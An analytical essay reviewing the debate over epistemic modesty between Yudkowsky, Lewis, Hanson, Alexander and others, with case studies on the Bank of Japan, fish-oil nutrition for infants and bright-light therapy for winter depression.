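The outside view leads to a silly conclusion about evolution. About half of Americans believe in creation, so about half of the people with an opinion are wrong, and someone who believes in evolution should apparently lower their confidence to 50%. That person might object that the best biologists agree with them. But creationists can reply that they have the most pious people and the greatest experts on Genesis, so both sides belong to the group of people who think their own side is better qualified. Alexander considers this a pathological use of the outside view and understands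 the temptation to dismiss it rudely. But he warns that it is sometimes exactly right to make people doubt their reasons for thinking they are the exception, as with the imaginary patient who trusts the archangel.

Alexander found this part of *Inadequate Equilibria* the most disappointing because it offers only vague advice about telling such cases apart. He also doubts Yudkowsky's suggestion that people like modesty because it stops low-status outsiders from claiming credit. Suppose John has never taken a mathematics class and announces a proof that P = NP, a famous claim about which problems computers can solve quickly. You can doubt him without caring about his status, because people like John are nearly always wrong. When the same rule of thumb leads people to the wrong conclusion, Alexander thinks the simpler explanation is that they misapplied a useful rule.

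### Avoided mistakes and a letter to Warren Buffett

Yudkowsky said he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people accomplish great things. Alexander calls this an artificial test, because the benefit of modesty is that it keeps you from hurting yourself. He gives the example of his father, whose modesty succeeded every time he didn't buy a time-share. He compares Yudkowsky's argument to an investment book that recommends always buying stocks because Warren Buffett bought stocks and nobody ever became a billionaire by not buying them. If a thousand people stake their savings on long shots and only ten get rich, the 990 who lost their money were as bold as the ten who got rich.

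This is a strong objection to judging modesty by its most admired practitioners, but Yudkowsky could still ask for evidence that modest people do better on average. Forecasting records allow that comparison, and it would reflect the mistakes that modest people avoid.

Alexander's more charitable reading is that Yudkowsky is writing for unusually rational readers, who lose more than they gain from the outside view. Yudkowsky says that the world would look extremely different if the average person were like his readers, and jokes that he will withdraw the claim if more than 30% of humanity reads the book. Alexander thinks the claim about the readers is probably true. But he compares the advice to a book that tells people they are great at investing and can't go wrong, in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett. Buffett would do well to follow the book, but anyone else who opened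 the package couldn't learn from it that they weren't Buffett.

The same difficulty returns at every level. You may trust yourself over an institution only under certain conditions, so you have to judge whether they hold, and then whether you are good at judging that. Yudkowsky advises spending most of your time on the object level and some of it on how reliable you and the authorities are. He recommends handling any further doubts with the reasoning skills you already have, because he thinks nothing new happens after the third level.

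This lets a person stop somewhere, but it doesn't make the stopping point reliable. Someone who habitually overrates themselves will probably do it again when they check. Yudkowsky's better suggestion in the same chapter is to record how predictions turn out and correct your estimates of people who do better or worse than you expected. A visible failure can correct someone whose own reflection would not. His example is a script he wrote against Anna Salamon's advice, which failed in front of a class.

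### Whether Rule M describes Lewis's view

Rule M, Yudkowsky's formal version of modesty, requires you to judge your fallibility only by the broad class of believers you belong to. It gives the silly answer of 50% for evolution, because it forbids you to consider how often biologists are wrong.

Lewis's view requires you to ask that, because you can't find your epistemic superiors without evidence about who is reliable. On the history of life, biologists are the obvious candidates, so a follower of Lewis would defer to them and believe in evolution. The two views agree in the hospital case. Under Rule M, each man must consider that people who think they are Jesus are almost always wrong, and Lewis would tell him to listen to his doctors.

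Strong modesty allows you to be an exception. If you had good evidence that you were reading an atomic clock and everyone else was reading a sundial, you should trust your own reading, and so should they. Lewis only rules out treating your conviction about the disputed question as proof that you are more reliable than the people who disagree. Rule M is therefore not a fair statement of his position, and the arguments about dreamers and mad superintelligences don't refute that position.

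A reader of Yudkowsky's chapter on LessWrong made a similar point about modest people in general. The reader said that almost all of them recommend modesty only to particular people on particular subjects, so they can defer on central banking and refuse to defer on God without contradicting themselves.

Lewis still has to explain how to recognise a superior. Creationists and biologists disagree about which qualifications matter as well as about fossils, so a person choosing between them has to use some of their own judgement. Another LessWrong discussion shows that the choice can be hard even without a religious dispute. One reader thought the modest way to settle Yudkowsky's quarrel with Salamon would have been to consult an experienced teacher, since neither had an impressive record. Someone else asked who the experts on teaching rationality would be. They might be school teachers, university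 lecturers, or the psychologists who discovered the biases and say they know little about curing them. Alexander's regress is a problem for Lewis too, although Lewis needs to trust his own judgement only when choosing whom to follow.

### Replies to Hanson

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Hanson had set an unfair standard. Nobody asks experts to prove they reason well before they express an opinion, and Mowshowitz found it absurd to demand data showing that avoiding mistakes in thinking makes people think better. He granted that it was legitimate to ask how large the effect was.

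His more important objection is that you don't have to be more meta-rational than the experts to disagree with them. You only need some evidence or analysis that they haven't fully taken into account. Suppose they give a theory 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. You have independent evidence that they haven't seen, and it is eight times as likely to turn up if the theory is false as if it is true. Your odds should then be 4 to 8, or about 33%. You now disagree with the experts about which answer is more likely, even though you may be no better at reasoning than they are.

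But you have to know that they haven't seen your evidence. If there is an even chance that their 80% already reflects it, your credence should be about 57%, halfway between 80% if it does and 33% if it doesn't, and you should still lean towards their answer. Their reaction when you tell them also matters. Mowshowitz thinks you may keep disagreeing even if they hear your facts and don't change their minds. On Hanson's account of disagreement, their lack of interest is itself evidence, because they may know of a flaw you missed.

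Ben Pace, a LessWrong writer, offers a way to decide when to discount experts' lack of interest. He thinks Hanson was wrong to call the two halves of the book disconnected, because the first half teaches the skill that the second half assumes. Someone who studies how institutions fail learns where experts are likely to have overlooked something and where they have good reason to be careful. If journals would never publish a certain result, for instance, experts' silence about it is only weak evidence against it.

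Pace admits that he would welcome clear empirical evidence for the skill. Yudkowsky warns about careless inadequacy arguments, so knowing the method doesn't guarantee using it well.

Sarah Constantin, another blogger, thought the exchange mixed up different kinds of "should". If someone knows better than you in every relevant way, you are by definition more likely to be right if you listen to her, but you may still have a right to be wrong in other senses. Free societies don't punish people for false beliefs, and people who fear punishment think badly. Discovery also requires guesses that mostly fail, although this doesn't justify habits that push you towards error. Constantin also thought people may be more creative if they can consider a false idea without recoiling from it. These are good reasons to let people disagree, but they don't make a dissenter more likely to be right about an existing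 dispute. The reason about discovery resembles Hanson's exception for major advances.

### Looking for contradictions between fields

Hanson later described a method that he thinks lets a person be contrarian and usually right. You learn the standard results of many fields, look for places where two fields contradict each other, and work out which is more likely to be correct. *The Promise of Polymath LLMs* explains why many such contradictions should remain to be found. Ten fields form 45 pairs, and few people study the pairs. Experts in one field usually know only the public version of another and resist corrections from it. Organisers of a conference on two fields invite the most prestigious people from each, who have seldom worked on both. Hanson hopes that large language models, which cover most subjects in some depth, could do much of the searching.

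He contrasts this with online communities, including the rationalists, that invent their own abstractions and trust them too much because members trust each other more than they trust outsiders. He thinks this has misled them about the risks of AI in particular, and that established ideas from biology, culture or economics would serve them better.

The method supplies part of what Hanson found missing in 2017. It uses a fault in academic institutions to explain why a particular error might survive, and you can tell from a contradiction that somebody is wrong without thinking highly of yourself. Choosing a side is harder. Suppose each field is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. If they contradict each other, each has only a 47% chance of being right, and there is a 5% chance that both are wrong. If one field is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, the better field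 is right in about 79% of their contradictions, but you have to know which field is better. Hanson says this often isn't hard. One of his readers asked what feedback would show him if he had chosen wrongly, which is close to the question Hanson had put to Yudkowsky.

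## Which experts to trust, and how claims to beat them have fared

Lewis raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose someone in the early 1940s wanted to know whether a bomb could soon be thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. A modest person would have to decide whether the question was about explosives or physics before deferring to anyone.

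Belief in God raises a similar problem. Most people believe, while most philosophers don't. Most philosophers of religion, who have spent the longest studying the arguments, do believe, but many of them may have entered the field because they were already religious.

Lewis suggests ways to choose between groups of experts without answering the question yourself. You can ask whether explosives experts who talked to the physicists came round to their view. You can also look at what third parties did after hearing both sides. The American and German governments both acted as if the physicists might be right. Or you can break the question into parts and defer to the relevant experts on each. Astronomers who thought space travel was impossible agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration it required. But the astronomers had no special knowledge of whether an engine could produce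 it, so on that point the rocket scientists were the experts.

Lewis admits that this starts to look like the inside view, and that so many judgement calls make it easy to reach the answer you wanted. Carl Shulman, who discussed the essay with him, suspected that on hard cases Lewis would either end up with absurd credences or quietly abandon modesty. Lewis responded by publishing his figures.

| Proposition | Lewis's credence | Main reasons |
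|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Well-informed people tend towards atheism, but some excellent thinkers are religious |
| Libertarian free will | 0.1 | A sizeable minority of philosophers and other intelligent people accept it |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Believers did not reach the belief independently, and historians lean against it |
| Cold fusion has occurred | 0.00001 | Scientists overwhelmingly reject it, and its supporters seem much less reliable |
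| Extrasensory perception | 0.000001 | Scientists reject it almost unanimously, and its researchers have a poor record |

None of these figures is absurd, but they depend heavily on Lewis's judgement. About a third of humanity is Christian, so giving everyone's view equal weight would put the credence in the resurrection at around 0.3, sixty times his figure. The difference comes from how much he discounts believers who learned their religion from each other, and how much weight he gives to historians. Another modest person could weigh these groups differently and reach a very different figure.

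One commenter on the essay pointed out that giving peers equal weight implies very little until you say who your peers are. People who think they have no peers can accept the rule and ignore everyone. Lewis's practical conclusions also depend on believing that you have peers and superiors on most important questions, and that you can recognise them.

*How modest should you be*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that people's arguments on a disputed question can help you recognise which experts to trust on it. In its example, Geoff and Hilda seem equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work, until Geoff defends his opinion with homeopathy. Lewis would let you trust Geoff less for using homeopathy on other medical questions, and the post finds no good reason to ignore it when he uses it on this one. The post accepts that someone who misunderstands trade could dismiss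 every trade economist in the same way, but blames that person's bad reasoning rather than the principle of judging experts by their arguments.

How much you should mark someone down depends on how well you can spot a bad argument. Suppose one in ten people who look like Hilda's equals is unreliable, and you would find fault with 90% of the unreliable people's arguments. If you would wrongly fault 5% of the reliable people's arguments, then finding fault with Geoff's argument raises the chance that he is unreliable from 10% to 67%. If you would wrongly fault 60% of them, that chance rises only to 14%. Most educated people can see what is wrong with homeopathy, but few can judge an economist's model of trade. Geoff is also an easy case for Lewis, because scientists reject homeopathy and a modest person could mark him down by deferring to them.

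People also choose the wrong experts without noticing. A commenter on the post complained that much of the American public treats anyone with a medical degree as an authority on how air carrying a virus moves through a building. Another participant admitted having relied on AI researchers to predict when human-level AI would arrive, although those researchers are skilled at building AI, not at forecasting long-term trends.

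### When to dismiss the experts

Someone who rejects a whole group of experts as biased or badly motivated has to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Lewis describes four ways people fail to answer it.

- They remove only one of the experts' advantages. If economists predict badly, that doesn't favour you unless you predict better, and economists still know more about the economy.
- Their criticism applies to them too. Political bias may distort professional economics, but it probably distorts amateur economics just as much.
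- The fault affects only the experts, but isn't big enough. Drug companies want evidence that sells their products. Such evidence is easier to get for a drug that works, so their research may still be a better guide than an amateur's reading.
- They defeat one group of experts and overlook another. If you distrust academic philosophers on consciousness, you should still ask whether intelligent people outside universities who have thought hard about it agree with you.

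Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan does fairly well on this test. The Bank's governors received no bonus if the economy grew, but this weak incentive didn't affect the economists he relied on. Well-known economists, including Ben Bernanke, had also criticised the Bank. But he passes largely because he had other experts to defer to.

Lewis describes a bet for people who think they have evidence that the experts lack. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. If the expert moves substantially towards the contrarian's view, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the contrarian does.

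Aaronson draws a simpler test from the book's account of incentives, which is that dissent is most plausible where insiders may already agree with the dissenter but can't act on it. He can therefore believe that a blogger could be right about the Bank of Japan, but not that one has found a mispriced IBM share or an easy proof that P ≠ NP.

Yet Aaronson doubts that bad incentives explain most institutional failures. His impression from his own fights with bureaucracies is that about two thirds of the time, a single person could have fixed the problem without losing anything and chose not to. A reader objected that the book is mostly about systems for acquiring knowledge, not bureaucracies. If Aaronson is right, studying incentives will help you predict only a minority of failures, and you will have to discover the rest case by case.

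### Contrarians and forecasters

Lewis says the people his community admires as successful contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose few big successes pay for many failures. He thinks a good contrarian's attack on a consensus should make you less confident in it, but not make you switch sides. For example, if most contrarian claims have a 5% chance of being true and one person's have a 30% chance, that person is well worth listening to even though they are usually wrong.

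Lewis gives no names or data. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and his circle have a very strong record, and that Lewis seemed to be using it as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Neither listed the claims and how they turned out, so it is hard to separate skill from luck. If a thousand people each make five bold claims with an independent 10% chance of being true, about nine will get at least three right by luck alone.

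Even a good record doesn't settle how much to defer to a community. *Ingroup deference* proposes giving more weight to one that has been right before when it disagreed with the mainstream. It also considers the objection that outsiders can see the same record, so you need a reason to be more impressed by it than they are.

Forecasting tournaments score their participants' predictions, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock used them to identify "superforecasters", who outperform the average participant year after year. In a comment on Yudkowsky's chapter about Rule M, a reader suggested that he enter a tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and try to qualify as a superforecaster. The reader said that carefully combined forecasts beat almost every individual, and that the few people who did better were mostly lucky.

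Someone replied that superforecasters are evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because they show that a person can be unusually accurate and know it. The first reader answered that modesty has never required treating everyone as a peer. Tetlock had told this reader that superforecasters' forecasts were 10 to 30 times as useful as other people's.

Both findings fit Lewis's view, since superforecasters have a scored record to justify their confidence, and each should still expect to do worse than a good combination of their forecasts. Yudkowsky had no comparable record in economics or medicine.

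The discussion then turned to extremising, which means moving a combined forecast further from 50%. Suppose two people think a coin is probably close to fair, as firmly as if they had seen 10 heads in 20 flips. Each then sees a different 40 flips with 32 heads, and estimates the chance of heads at 42/60, or 0.7. Together they have the equivalent of 74 heads in 100 flips, so they should move to 0.74.

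According to the commenters, extremising improves the combined forecasts of ordinary participants but worsens those of superforecasters. One commenter thought superforecasters had already taken account of each other's evidence, as a modest person would. The result also fits another commenter's suggestion that they might just be ignoring weaker forecasters.

Tetlock's advice also differs from Yudkowsky's on when to use the outside view. A blogger's review of the book, also titled *Book Review*, notes that Yudkowsky expects the outside view to fail in novel situations, where it is unclear which past cases are relevant. Tetlock says that nothing is completely unique and that superforecasters search creatively for comparisons even in such situations. He recommends balancing the two views, and the reviewer suspects that Tetlock knows more about the subject than Yudkowsky does.

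### The Bank of Japan

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky calls two of his main examples, Japan and the bright lamps, cherry-picked. He also reports that he was badly wrong to endorse Gary Taubes's theories about obesity, lost a bet that AI would improve more slowly than a friend expected, and lost $25 betting that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson. Examples he picked himself can show, if they hold up, that outsiders sometimes beat official experts, but they can't show how often, because nobody knows how many other claims he could have chosen.

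Yudkowsky claimed that Japan's central bank was creating too little money and that this had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky says that inflation-adjusted output then grew by 2.3%, after trending downward, and treats this as evidence that the economy had been short of money.

A commenter on the chapter doubted that the earlier policy was such an obvious failure. Between 1992 and 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6%.

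The new policy's results already looked disappointing two years before the book came out. Hausman and Wieland (2015) found that it had weakened the yen and raised share prices but had little effect on the rest of the economy. Output grew by 0.9% a year from late 2012 to mid-2015, and forecasters still expected inflation to stay half a point to a point below the Bank's 2% target. By mid-2016 the Bank had almost tripled the monetary base, the money it issues directly, but one measure of underlying inflation was 0.4%.

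Matthew Barnett argues in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* that Yudkowsky got this example wrong and that the error undermines a key point in the book. Some readers replied that the Bank never kept inflation high enough to test Yudkowsky's advice. If so, the advice is untested, and the book was wrong to present the example as a success.

Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky had followed, thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Sumner pointed out that share prices rose as if investors expected growth, and unemployment fell well below its level in the boom of 2006. The working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, which held back total output. But he accepted that creating money doesn't raise output in the long run. The claim about trillions is therefore true only if the shortfall was large and lasting. An economy that produces about $5 trillion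 a year would have to run 5% below capacity for eight years to lose $2 trillion.

Even if Yudkowsky was right, the case is a poor test of modesty. *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* recalls that prominent foreigners were already berating Japan's policymakers around 2002 for refusing their advice on how to end deflation. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter said he would have sided with Sumner even without understanding the argument, because Sumner and similar economists had good records. Yudkowsky concedes that, of his proposals, governments will tend to try the most mainstream ones.

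### Fish oil for infants

Some newborns can't digest food, so doctors feed them through a vein. The standard American fluid took its fat from soybean oil, and many babies who depended on it developed liver disease. Yudkowsky argued that a fluid with a better mix of fats could save them, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was keeping it from most of them. He cited a trial of babies who already had liver damage. Three of the 42 given fish oil died and one needed a liver transplant, while twelve of the 49 given soybean oil died and six needed transplants.

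Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the figures don't show whether the two groups were equally ill to begin with. Better evidence was hard to get, as Alexander recounts in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*. In 2004 doctors at Boston Children's Hospital gave Omegaven, the European fish-oil product, to a baby with liver disease who was likely to die, and he recovered. They later ran one small randomised trial, in which Omegaven cut deaths by a factor of four. The hospital then refused to run a larger one because it would have meant giving some babies the soybean fluid. In Hong Kong, parents in another trial demanded that their babies get the fish oil, and the researchers gave in.

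Yudkowsky put too much of the blame for the delay on the FDA, which approved the hospital's first import of Omegaven within 48 hours and helped to pay for the small trial. Funders rejected almost 20 grant proposals, journals showed little interest in the case reports, and the manufacturer didn't apply for approval until 2012 because the disease was rare and the process was expensive. Alexander still blames the cost of the approval system for much of the delay. This history supports Yudkowsky's general theory that several faults can keep a bad practice in place.

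Texas Children's Hospital had used Omegaven under special permission for over a decade when the FDA approved it on 27 July 2018 (Texas Children's, 2018). The hospital treated nearly 300 babies with it, according to Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018). The claim Yudkowsky repeated, that only the Boston hospital could provide the right fluid in 2012, was therefore wrong.

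Yudkowsky was right about the main point, and he made it before the approval. Alexander's *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story* cites news reports and blogs that had criticised the delay since 2013, as well as Yudkowsky's book. However, the approval covers only children who already have the liver disease, while Yudkowsky wanted to change the fats in infants' intravenous food generally. When Alexander wrote his history, no large, high-quality trials had compared Omegaven with the older fluids.

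A modest outsider might have been right or wrong about Omegaven, depending on which experts they trusted. The doctors who used it believed in it. But when the Boston team described their early results in animals, colleagues told them that everyone knew the fats weren't to blame.

### Bright lamps for winter depression

Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression. A light box hadn't helped her, but time in sunny Chile had. He hung 65 bright bulbs in each of two rooms, for about $600, and her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter. The next winter she spent most of her time under fewer lights and improved less. He couldn't find a published study of the idea, and predicted that it would work often enough to be worth trying when other treatments had failed.

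Researchers had in fact already used very bright rooms. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* describes rooms at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, which scientists built to study how light affects hormones and later adapted for treatment studies. There was also some evidence against the idea that more light is always better. Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011), in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, found that bluish light at 750 lux worked as well as standard light at 10,000 lux. (Lux measures how much light reaches a surface.)

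One recovery is weak evidence, because people with winter depression often improve under a placebo. *BioClock*, the protocol for a newer trial of light therapy, summarises a study of 96 patients in which 61% recovered under bright light and 32% under dim light. But Yudkowsky's wife had already tried a light box without success, and she did better with more bulbs than with fewer.

Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) tested a similar treatment in a randomised trial, reported in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*. Lumens measure a lamp's total light output, and 65 of Yudkowsky's bulbs would give about 52,000, so the trial's lamps gave roughly twice as much light as the bulbs in one of his rooms. In *Preprint is out! 100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, a post announcing the results, the researchers thanked the LessWrong and effective altruism communities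 for inspiring the study.

For four weeks, some of the trial's 62 participants spent at least six hours a day in a very bright room at home, while the others sat in front of a standard light box for half an hour a day. Both groups improved by similar amounts, according to *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, a review of treatments for depression. This suggests the bright room is a reasonable alternative to the box, but not that it is better. A trial this small could miss a moderate difference between them. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, have since planned a trial of whole-room lamps with parallel beams that imitate sunlight.

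Yudkowsky's prediction was about people who hadn't responded to other treatments, and an average over all patients can't show whether very bright rooms help this group. Lewis would have had little objection to the original experiment, because he thinks people are usually the best judges of what works for them. He becomes sceptical only when they generalise from their own case to everyone else's.
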